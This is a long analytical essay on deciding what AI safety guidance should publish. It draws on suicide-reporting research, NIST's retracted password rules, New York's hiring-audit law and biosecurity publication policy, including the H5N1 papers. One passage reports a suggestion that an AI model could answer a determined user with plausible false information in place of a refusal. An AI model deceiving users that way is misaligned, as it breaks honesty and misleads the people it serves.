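Estimates vary between studies. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, used daily figures from South Korea for 2005 to 2018 and estimated that suicides rose 16.4% within a day of reports of a celebrity suicide. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* reviews a study of 109 cases in Japan that found an immediate rise of 4.7%. It also cites research in which reports about entertainers and politicians had an effect, but reports about notorious villains and business leaders did not.

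Researchers cannot assign news coverage at random, so other events may explain part of any rise in suicides. They also choose which deaths to study, and could leave out deaths that had no effect. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* criticises earlier work for using single or self-selected cases, often without explaining the choice.

Many countries have responded with voluntary guidelines for journalists. These advise against describing methods or sensationalising a death. They also encourage stories about people who came through a crisis, which some studies link to fewer suicides. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, news items were 33% more likely to avoid describing the method, with a plausible range of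 15% to 53%. They were also 56% more likely to give the public accurate facts about suicide and its prevention.

It is much less certain whether the guidelines saved lives. Only three of the studies counted suicides, one in Austria and two in Canada, and Scotti Requena and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from them. The Austrian study compared the 17 years before the country's guidelines with the 18 years after, and much else could have changed in that time. Scotti Requena and colleagues nevertheless judge that guidelines are unlikely to cause harm and may do some good.

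Two of these findings bear on technical guidance. First, naming a particular option seems to have an effect even when the option is not a secret. Some people may only have switched methods, but total deaths also rose, which suggests that switching is not the whole explanation. Second, voluntary advice can change what publishers print, although nobody has shown how much harm it prevents.

The percentages themselves do not apply to a technical appendix. News of a celebrity's death reaches millions, some of them already in distress, and part of the effect may come from identifying with the person who died, which would explain why it matters who the celebrity was. A technical appendix has few readers and offers nobody to identify with, and most of the attacks of concern take skill and resources. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a hypothesis paper on media exposure and violence, also treats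 suicide as the best-established imitation effect and separates that evidence from research on mass killings and copycat crime, which differs in its outcomes, populations and methods.

### Reasons to give the warning anyway

Warnings also reach people who can do something about the danger. Klein said that his programme on smallpox was meant to alert officials that doctors needed training to recognise the disease. Leitenberg reports that some scientists and politicians privately accept that the threat of bioterrorism is exaggerated, but argue that spending on prevention and response would otherwise be inadequate. He complains that the United States spent $33 billion without a risk analysis. If he is right, warnings can mobilise defenders effectively but misdirect their efforts, which is another reason to keep warnings accurate.

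Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start projects on long-term risks, has summarised arguments on both sides of the debate about information hazards. One argument is that a full list of risks helps defenders more than attackers, particularly if it leaves out technical details, because defenders need to know about every risk, whereas an attacker needs technical knowledge of only one. This is a good argument for compiling the list but a weaker one for publishing it, because some of the defenders who need it could receive it privately.

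Another argument is that mentioning a threat already in the news adds little risk. Nonlinear's summary also gives the opposing view, that a typical criminal is not a mastermind and may pick up an idea that experts consider obvious. Its example is tampering with medicine capsules, which was long possible before publicity led to a run of cases. Both views can be right about different passages. By 2026, a guideline that named biological misuse of AI as a concern was repeating what newspapers, governments and developers had said for years. But a guideline that named a neglected weakness in a widely used product might give some readers a new idea, even if the weakness had already appeared in a specialist journal.

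Zhang and colleagues found that AI models greatly improved beginners' results on computer-based biology tasks. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that the work documents a potential "barrier-lowering" attention hazard, because it shows that people with little training can perform at or above expert level. They published because they thought withholding the finding would hide a fast-changing risk and hold back work on governance, training and access controls, but they left out operational detail and reported mainly aggregated results.

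Zhang and colleagues deserve credit for naming the hazard, and the case for publishing is reasonable, since developers and governments can act on the result. But leaving out operational detail does little to reduce an attention hazard, which comes from the headline finding. Klein made a similar distinction when he said that journalists avoid giving out a "recipe". Al-Zawahiri remembered a claim that the weapons were easy to make, and a report can make that claim without a recipe. A stronger defence of the study would be that the public was already discussing whether AI could help beginners with biology, so it added more to the evidence than to the publicity. The impact statement doesn't estimate either effect.

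### When removing a passage attracts attention

A publisher who decides to remove a warning may still draw attention to the danger by how they remove it. A blacked-out paragraph under a heading about one type of attack shows readers where the sensitive material is, as does an appendix that appears in a public draft but not in the final version. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

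People often call this the Streisand effect. Its frequency is hard to estimate because successful suppression goes unnoticed. Nonlinear's summary quotes the observation that most accounts recycle the same ten or so examples, so "we can see the numerator, but not the denominator". The effect also depends on somebody noticing the removal, so a publisher is much less likely to draw attention by leaving material out of the first public draft than by withdrawing it later.

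Refusals by AI models raise a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a refusal is easy to recognise as a safety measure and may prompt a determined user to try another route. They suggest that a plausible wrong answer could waste that user's time instead. Publishers of guidance cannot use this tactic, because defenders would also act on the false information.

Publishers can make omissions less informative by applying the same rule throughout a document. If a standards body leaves exact prompts out of every chapter, readers can't infer anything about biology from their absence in the biology chapter. A general note explaining the rule would let readers know that something is missing without pointing to the most dangerous part. However, a blanket rule also removes harmless prompts that developers could have used in their own tests. Leaving material out without any note would attract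 even less attention, but outside reviewers would have no reason to ask what was missing.

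## When guidance is misread, or followed where it does not fit

Removing dangerous detail does not help readers who mean well but get the guidance wrong. Their mistakes take five main forms:

- They use guidance outside its intended scope. US states have written NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk into law.
- They treat a minimum as a target. One auditing firm built a product around the few bias tests that New York City requires for hiring software.
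- They take a completed checklist as proof of safety. Some employers and software vendors have presented those New York audits as fuller evidence of fairness than they are.
- They take a proxy measure for the thing itself. The same audits can give software a perfect score even if it puts only men at the top of the list.
- They follow advice after it has gone out of date. Many organisations kept NIST's old password rules for years after NIST had dropped them.

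### NIST's password rules

In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, drafted an appendix on passwords for a guideline on how federal agencies should check the identity of people using their online services. NIST published the guideline in 2004 as Special Publication 800-63. It became the best-known authority for the advice that people should mix capitals, digits and symbols in their passwords and change them regularly.

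In the appendix, Burr measured a password's strength in bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. He gave the first character 4 bits and each of the next seven 2 bits, so an ordinary eight-character password had 18. Requiring capitals and symbols added 6 bits, and checking the password against a dictionary added up to 6 more. By this measure, the two rules together made a password up to about 4,000 times harder to guess.

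Burr had little evidence for these figures. He told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that he had asked to study real passwords on NIST's own systems, but the administrators refused. He relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s instead. NIST admitted in the appendix that it had little data on the passwords people choose under particular rules.

Regular password changes predated NIST's guideline. In 1985, the US Department of Defense had recommended replacing passwords at least once a year. NIST's guideline lent the practice authority, and government agencies, universities and companies adopted their own versions, often with a 90-day limit. The payment card industry also wrote a 90-day limit into its security standard in 2004. In *Where Do Security Policies Come From?* (2010), Florêncio and Herley compared the password rules of 75 websites. The strictest were mostly at universities and government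 bodies, not at the sites with the most to lose from an attack. They argued that these institutions could annoy their users without losing them, because the users had nowhere else to go.

The best-known test of forced changes came from the University of North Carolina, which required users to change their passwords every three months. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from more than 10,000 closed accounts, with 4 to 15 successive passwords per account. They unscrambled about 60% of the passwords. For 7,752 accounts, they recovered at least one password that the user had later replaced, so they could test whether the old password gave away the new one.

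Many users who were forced to change their passwords made only a small change, such as capitalising a different letter or raising the final digit by one. Given an old password, the researchers' program could find the next one in fewer than five guesses for 17% of these accounts, few enough to try on a live login page. With a stolen file of scrambled passwords, it could find the current password for 41% of accounts within about three seconds each. The study shows that a change often failed to shut out somebody who already knew the old password, which was one of the main reasons for requiring changes. It does not prove that forced changes made people choose worse passwords, because it had no comparison group of users who were free to keep theirs.

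Forced password changes give only modest protection, even when users choose each new password at random. Suppose an attacker needs a year to try every possible password. Changing the password every quarter lowers the attacker's chance of finding it within the year from 100% to about 68%, because the attacker has a 25% chance each quarter. *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies* (Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2015) concluded that the benefit was minor at best.

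The complexity rules also protected passwords less than the entropy figures suggested. Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues (2010) ran password-guessing programs against large sets of leaked passwords and found that NIST's entropy estimate was not a valid measure of how well a password resists attack. Attackers know that people tend to satisfy such rules in the same few ways, with a capital at the start and a digit at the end.

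NIST reversed its advice in 2017, saying that organisations should not require mixtures of character types or regular password changes. It told them to force a change when there was evidence that somebody had stolen the password, and to reject common and previously leaked passwords. In 2025 NIST banned the two practices it had advised against and set a minimum of 15 characters where a password is the only protection. Burr said that he regretted much of what he had written.

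Until 2017, an agency with strict password complexity rules was following NIST's advice as written, and the fault lay in the guidance. Companies that copied the rules for their own office computers used them outside their intended scope. Organisations that kept the rules after 2017 were following advice that NIST had withdrawn, though some had little choice. The 2022 edition of the payment card standard still required password changes every 90 days in systems protected by a password alone, unless the business continuously assessed the security of each account.

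### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences by race and sex. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The law sets no limit on how large the differences may be.

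The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The rule is only a rule of thumb, so a ratio above 0.8 does not show that a tool is fair.

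In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the audits that employers were supposed to publish. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The sample came mainly from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so it is weak evidence about lower-paid work.

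A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that the law does not cover the one it uses. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their procedures. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

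Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Employers and software developers have a strong incentive to aim for 0.8, but selective publication may better explain why so few ratios were lower. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fell short of 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search.

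There is clearer evidence that the law's minimum requirements shaped what auditors sell. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their company, Eticas.ai, adapted its broader auditing method into a tool for meeting those requirements. They also list the requirements' limits, including which groups the tests cover. But an employer that wants only to comply has little reason to pay for the broader audit.

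In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. News reports had said the law made companies prove their software was free from racial and gender bias, and some employers and vendors described the audits in similar terms. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that the audits were too incomplete to support such claims.

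One reason is that many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose an audit reports that a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex, and the tool rejected them all. If all 50 were women, the tool selected only 45 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.6. These numbers are invented, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide ratios below 0.8 in the real audits.

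The measure itself can also mislead. For tools that give candidates a score, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued that this test cannot reliably detect bias because it leaves out how scores are spread above and below the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues found a similar failure in real recruitment data. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that carries out such audits.

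The law is still in force, but the city has enforced it poorly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city's enforcement agency had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. The agency has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

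### A voluntary framework in state law

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. The framework describes what good risk management should achieve and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. NIST states in the text that the suggested actions are not a checklist.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required businesses to take reasonable care when they used AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* explains that a business could show this care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework.

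Colorado's governor signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, a month before the original was due to take effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them seek human review. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), it drops the safe harbour for companies that follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Mondaq expects businesses to keep using such frameworks anyway, as evidence of reasonable care if somebody sues them.

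A Texas law that took effect on 1 January 2026 offers narrower protection. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's companion document on generative AI or another recognised framework. The law refers to the most recent version of NIST's document, so the legal standard should change when NIST revises it.

Borrowing a framework like this saves lawmakers from writing technical rules that they may lack the staff to write well, and it rewards companies for doing something useful. But NIST wrote the framework to help organisations think about risk, not to help a court decide whether they had managed it well enough. A company could set a high limit on acceptable risk, document its reasoning carefully and claim to be consistent with the text. A legislature that uses such guidance as a legal test should specify which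 parts count and what evidence would show that a company had followed them.

### When too little detail misleads

The password rules were very precise, but vague guidance can also cause problems, as New York City's Local Law 144 shows. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how they get access to a system, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Two auditors could therefore follow the same rules and reach results that can't be compared.

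Model reports can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model included scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark in which models look for problems in laboratory procedures. The report listed the same score, 59%, for o3 and an earlier model, o1, so a reader could easily conclude that o3 was no better at this kind of work.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, explain why that conclusion was probably wrong. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

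| Answer format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| Identify all correct answers (SecureBio's recommendation) | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached the limit of what it could measure. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and it could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation because SecureBio published it later. But OpenAI did not explain in its report how the format might affect the comparison, although it clearly explained a change to the answer format for another biology benchmark in the same report.

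An explanation of this kind gives an attacker almost no help. Readers needed to know that the format was easier and that equal scores might therefore hide a difference. OpenAI could have told them this without publishing any of the questions. Much of the detail that prevents misapplication is similarly of little use to attackers, because it concerns the limits of a test or rule, not dangerous biology or working attacks. The main exception is elicitation settings, which can help attackers as well as reviewers.

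### Specific rules or general principles

Several organisations raised these problems with NIST when it asked for comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, its guideline on misuse. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, objected that the draft recommended practices for which no technical guidance yet existed. SIIA (2024) asked NIST to provide that guidance or, where it could not, to label the practice "aspirational" and indicate when guidance might follow. It warned that regulators might otherwise require companies to follow voluntary recommendations that nobody knew how to meet, and cited Colorado's AI Act as an example of NIST guidance becoming law.

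SIIA's members would have to comply with such requirements, so they benefit from a label that makes a practice sound optional. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants much greater caution from AI developers, made almost the same request. In its *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024), MIRI objected to "overly optimistic language" that might imply a level of assurance no developer can achieve. It asked NIST to separate what developers can do now from what they hope to do later, and to say plainly which practices are not yet feasible or reliable. It worried that weak tests would create a false sense of security. The case for stating what is unproven is strong when both an industry body and a sharp critic of the industry ask for it.

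SIIA and MIRI disagree about what should follow from the admission. SIIA wanted expectations to match what is technically feasible. MIRI thought that if nobody can reliably measure a powerful model's capabilities, releasing it widely may be wrong. The word "aspirational" does not settle this, and a company could read it as permission to do nothing. A better label would include what is missing and what to do in the meantime. For example, NIST could say that no reliable method exists for estimating the probability of an attack, so developers should rely on direct tests of what the model can do.

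Five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research institute, focused on which developers should follow which recommendations. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the draft's size criterion, and thought that few, if any, posed serious risks. Developers of harmless models might therefore take needless precautions. The researchers proposed more extensive duties for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and lighter ones for the rest, such as fewer and less detailed threat profiles. They also asked NIST to rank its practices by priority, so that developers who could not do everything at once would know where to start.

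They acknowledged that their threshold is another proxy. Like the draft's size criterion, it can miss small biological models. They therefore wanted NIST to keep its definition of the models covered somewhat ambiguous, but to list clear inclusions and exclusions and note that parts of the guideline might suit specialised biological tools. They also advised NIST to tone down its recommendations on setting limits for acceptable risk, since no best practice existed. They wanted NIST to add detail, as suggestions, where it had not said how to estimate risk.

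The AI Alliance, in its response to the draft, favoured recommendations that developers of any kind of model could apply flexibly, while the privacy group EPIC wanted actionable measures backed by strong incentives and accountability. Flexible principles suit more cases and stay current longer than specific rules, but they leave difficult judgements to companies with a stake in the answer. Specific rules are easier to follow and check, particularly for small developers without specialist staff, but people may be tempted to satisfy only the wording.

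The password case suggests that evidence matters more than the choice between specific rules and general objectives. NIST's current advice is as specific as the advice it replaced, since it gives an exact minimum length and forbids particular practices. It is better because researchers had by then studied large numbers of real passwords. Where such evidence exists, a publisher should give a specific rule and explain its purpose, so that readers can recognise when following the rule would defeat that purpose. Where evidence is lacking, stating the objective and suggesting methods is safer.

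### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to state who a document is for and what it leaves out. NIST made the limits of AI 800-1 more explicit in its second draft. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, CDT welcomed the change but added that developers should not stop managing a risk, such as unlawful discrimination, because the guidance excludes it. A scope statement should therefore point to guidance on the risks it excludes. It also needs a definition that outsiders can check. New York's definition depends on how much weight an employer privately gives to a score, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law applies.

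Statements of confidence help only if they stay with the advice. Burr's appendix admitted how little data it rested on, but organisations copied the rules without the admission. Caveats in an introduction or appendix are easily lost. A publisher could state in a short note beside each recommendation whether it rests on experiments, experience in other industries or expert judgement. A legislator or consultant copying the recommendation would then have to remove the note deliberately.

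An expiry date can prompt a publisher to review old advice, but the review has to examine the evidence. NIST kept its old method of estimating entropy in the 2011 and 2013 editions of its password guideline, even though the North Carolina study and the work on leaked passwords had already appeared. A fixed date may also come too late for AI guidance, because the basis for a recommendation can disappear in months. The GovAI researchers advised NIST to expect companies to meet the reporting requirements of President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order about four months later.

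An expiry date would work better combined with events that trigger an earlier review, such as a new kind of model, a failed safeguard or a change in a law that the guidance cites. With any expiry date, a useful safeguard could lapse because nobody had time to renew it. A publisher can reduce that risk by marking the advice as overdue for review and leaving it in place until a replacement is ready. Laws and industry standards that copy the text need the same treatment. The Texas approach of citing the latest version keeps the law up to date automatically, but it also lets a federal agency change the effect of a state law without a vote in the state.

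Worked examples are probably the most useful remedy for readers without specialist knowledge, because they show how a rule applies to a particular case. They should include a case where the rule fails. A guideline on hiring audits could show a tool that has a perfect impact ratio but recommends no women for interview. A guideline on model reports could set the two sets of virology scores side by side. But readers may copy an example without checking that it matches their own situation, so two contrasting examples are safer than one.

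None of these remedies has strong evidence behind it, but a publisher can test them with little effort before release. CDT recommends that developers prepare documents with the people who will use them. The publisher of a guideline could go further and give a few intended readers a draft, along with some cases the guideline covers and some it doesn't. If they apply the advice to the wrong cases, the publisher can revise the text before a legislature or another standards body copies it.

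## How biosecurity decided what should not be published

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, scientists and politicians in the United States began to ask whether research journals might help terrorists. Biologists have argued about it ever since, and their experience is the closest precedent for deciding what to leave out of AI safety guidance. The term "dual-use" in the title of AI 800-1 was already common in biology, where it describes research that could serve both medicine and weapons.

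### Seven kinds of experiment

Gerald Fink, a geneticist, chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in 2004 and usually called the Fink report. The committee named seven classes of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone carries them out or, failing that, before anyone publishes them in full detail. They are experiments that would:

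- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a microbe more harmful, or a harmless one harmful
- help a disease spread more easily
- change which species a microbe can infect
- help a microbe escape the tests that detect it
- make a microbe or toxin usable as a weapon.

Any such list poses some attention hazard, but this one is so general that a trained microbiologist could probably have guessed most of it.

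The Fink committee wanted the main review to happen before the work started, because scientists discuss their results at conferences and with colleagues long before they submit a paper. Scientists already submitted their plans for genetic engineering to a biosafety committee at their institution, and about 400 of these committees had registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Under the proposal, scientists would also state whether a project fell into one of the seven classes. The local committee would pass difficult cases to a national one, and the director of NIH might make the final decision.

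The committee preferred that journals review finished papers voluntarily, rather than that the government regulate them. It supported the US policy, in place since 1985, that basic research should circulate freely unless the government classified it. It opposed adding an intermediate category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology because it feared that vague rules would discourage scientists from working on defences against biological weapons.

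Journal editors had taken up the same problem in January 2003, when they met scientists and officials in Washington. The meeting led to the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), whose 32 signatories included Fink and the editors of *Nature* and *Science*. They agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, "although we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". If an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, the authors should change the paper or the journal should reject it. But the signatories also committed to publishing enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. They did not explain what an editor should do when other scientists need the dangerous detail to reproduce the work.

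In *"Statement on scientific publication and security" fails to provide necessary guidelines*, Falkow (2003) objected that the editors' statement lacked criteria. Hagmann, in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*, reported that some people saw the statement as an attempt to avoid heavy-handed regulation. The government was considering new requirements at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 briefing for members of Congress. The editors' approach left each journal to make its own judgement, and their motives do not settle whether that was right.

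The Fink committee also asked for a national board to advise on hard cases, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Its members are experts in biology, law, security and related fields. In 2005 the board reviewed two papers on reconstructing the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic and supported publishing both openly.

### The bird flu papers

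H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, nearly all after close contact with infected poultry. The virus did not pass easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to do so.

Two NIH-funded teams investigated this, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin and the other by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for people. In 2011 Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier submitted his to *Science*. The early review that the Fink committee wanted had not taken place, and according to the Congressional Research Service, NIH did not realise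 the results could be misused until the teams had submitted their papers.

The government asked NSABB for advice that autumn. The board concluded that full publication would do more harm than good. It recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the researchers to explain the public health benefits and the safety precautions they had taken. The board had never recommended cuts before. One member, Kenneth Berns, found the risk of misuse more frightening than in any earlier case, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

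In Bostrom's terms, the cuts would have removed a data hazard and left an idea hazard, because readers would still have learned that such a virus was possible. The board accepted this because it thought health officials needed to know that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, and that they could prepare for one without knowing how to make the virus.

The recommendation was not binding. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the board, had no power over journals, and an earlier attempt to discourage a journal from publishing a worrying paper had failed. Both journals voluntarily delayed publication, but their editors agreed to consider the cuts only if the government found a way to give the full details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In December 2011 officials said they would try to set up a secure system.

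### Why the full text could not go only to those who needed it

The government never produced that system, and the law was one of the main obstacles. Export controls restrict the transfer abroad of technology, including information, that could help someone make weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while scientists share their results openly, as Alice Gast, who co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explained in GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012). Once Kawaoka and Fouchier agreed to limited distribution, US and Dutch export controls took effect, and the two scientists could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues abroad, including some of the people the system was meant to serve. Even NSABB needed special licences before foreign experts at its meeting could read the revised papers, and those experts had to return their paper copies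 afterwards.

Restricting access to the results also posed a diplomatic problem. Under a WHO agreement, countries that supply influenza virus samples can expect to share in the benefits of research on them. If the United States kept results from those countries, some might stop sending samples. Influenza and public health experts discussed restricted access at a WHO meeting in February 2012. They recognized these difficulties and recommended publishing both papers in full, with a plan for explaining them to the public.

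A third set of problems was practical. *The Fight over Flu*, a comment in *Nature*, asked who would decide which scientists could see the full details and who would make sure those scientists did not pass them on. Nobody had agreed on answers before the board recommended the cuts.

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider the revised papers. It heard from the authors and received a classified security briefing. All the members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and they voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

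The majority thought neither revised paper would enable misuse in the near term. As they understood the papers, the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New field evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials monitor the virus. The majority also worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to withhold information that could protect their people.

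The six dissenters thought that anyone who wanted to misuse Fouchier's paper could do so immediately. They also doubted the benefits of publishing it. They thought existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus in time, and that watching for mutations found in a laboratory might distract from different ones in nature. Both sides had the same papers and briefing, so their disagreement was about how to interpret the evidence.

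It is hard to tell how much the lack of a sharing system influenced the vote. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, told National Public Radio that officials had said legal and security obstacles made selective sharing impossible. The choice then appeared to be between publishing everything and nothing. According to the board's later account, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), officials said only that they had not yet identified a mechanism and were still looking. The Congressional Research Service notes that the board never said how much weight it gave to each factor. The missing system probably made full publication more attractive, but the authors' clarifications had also changed what most members thought the papers would enable.

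The Dutch government kept its export controls after the US government lifted its own. Fouchier said he had to delay sending *Science* his revised paper because the journal would then have had a constitutional right to publish it. Both papers appeared in 2012 without the cuts the board had first requested. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which supported full publication. Its editors decided not to consider redacting key details from future papers or restricting those details to selected readers.

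### What the board learned from its own decisions

In its report of November 2012, NSABB described four features that might justify changing the content, timing or distribution of influenza research:

1. The work creates a strain that could do substantial harm to people or animals.
2. The harm could happen soon.
3. Countermeasures are missing, inadequate or vulnerable.
4. Misuse would need little extra information and only readily available skill, technology and materials.

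A paper need not have all four features. The board thought that if the possible harm were great enough, how soon it could happen or how easily someone could cause it might matter less. The fourth feature resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of sufficiency, and the third covers part of their question about whether defenders can respond.

The board also published the procedure it had used to weigh such papers. Reviewers first list the risks, including public misunderstanding as well as misuse. If the danger is so extreme that no benefit could outweigh it, they advise against communicating the work at all. Otherwise they list the benefits and when these would arrive, then choose among several options. The authors can add context or remove details, the journal can wait until a vaccine is available, or the findings can go to a smaller audience. The board acknowledged that no mechanism existed for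 the last option.

This is a better guide than the editors' 2003 statement because it tells reviewers what to look for and gives them options besides acceptance or rejection. Reviewers still have to use judgement. The board cited its own 12 to 6 vote as evidence that such assessments are subjective.

### How US policy on dual-use research works

The government introduced a new policy in the same week as NSABB's second review. It defined *dual-use research of concern* as life-science research that one can reasonably expect to provide knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. The policy covered a project only if it fit this definition, involved one of 15 agents and toxins, and included one of seven types of experiment. *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012) described the listed agents and toxins as those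 with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

The agencies that funded the research reviewed it. They had 90 days to check their current projects and then had to report twice a year. If a project met the tests, the agency agreed on a plan with the scientists or their institution to reduce the risk. The plan could change the experiment, add progress checks or settle in advance how the scientists would publish their results. If that was not enough, the agency could ask the scientists for voluntary redactions, or it could classify the work or stop funding it.

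Dual-use research of concern was a narrow category. In its first review, NIH put 10 of the 785 projects that used the listed agents and toxins in this category. Seven of the 10 involved influenza.

In 2024 the U.S. government combined its rules on this research with those on especially dangerous pathogens in the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a new policy to replace it and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning certain work that makes a biological agent more harmful.

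The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain research abroad, including any in what the government calls "countries of concern". According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, the scientist, the institution and the funding agency must each review a project and attest that it falls outside the banned categories before the work or funding can go ahead. An independent body will evaluate research that might be dangerous.

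The criteria are closer to the Fink report's than the policy changes might suggest. The policy covers seven harmful outcomes. Wain-Hobson, a critic of such research who welcomes the ban, notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that most of them appeared in the committee's list. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) includes among the outcomes bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent, which the committee did not list as a separate class. The larger change is that reviewers no longer start from a short list of pathogens. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new approach as based on the research's potential consequences.

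A test based on consequences can cover a hazard that nobody thought to list, but two reviewers may apply it differently. ASPR presents the policy as a single, clear standard, but in September 2026 RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* still recommended that agencies adopt objective, defined criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research.

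Agencies had 90 days to set up the independent review body and 120 days to publish detailed guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Those deadlines fell in October and November 2026. NIH said projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until its own requirements were in place. NIH is also rewriting the older rules that the Fink committee built its plan on. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a biosafety policy that would cover all biological hazards, not only genetic engineering, and strengthen the local committees.

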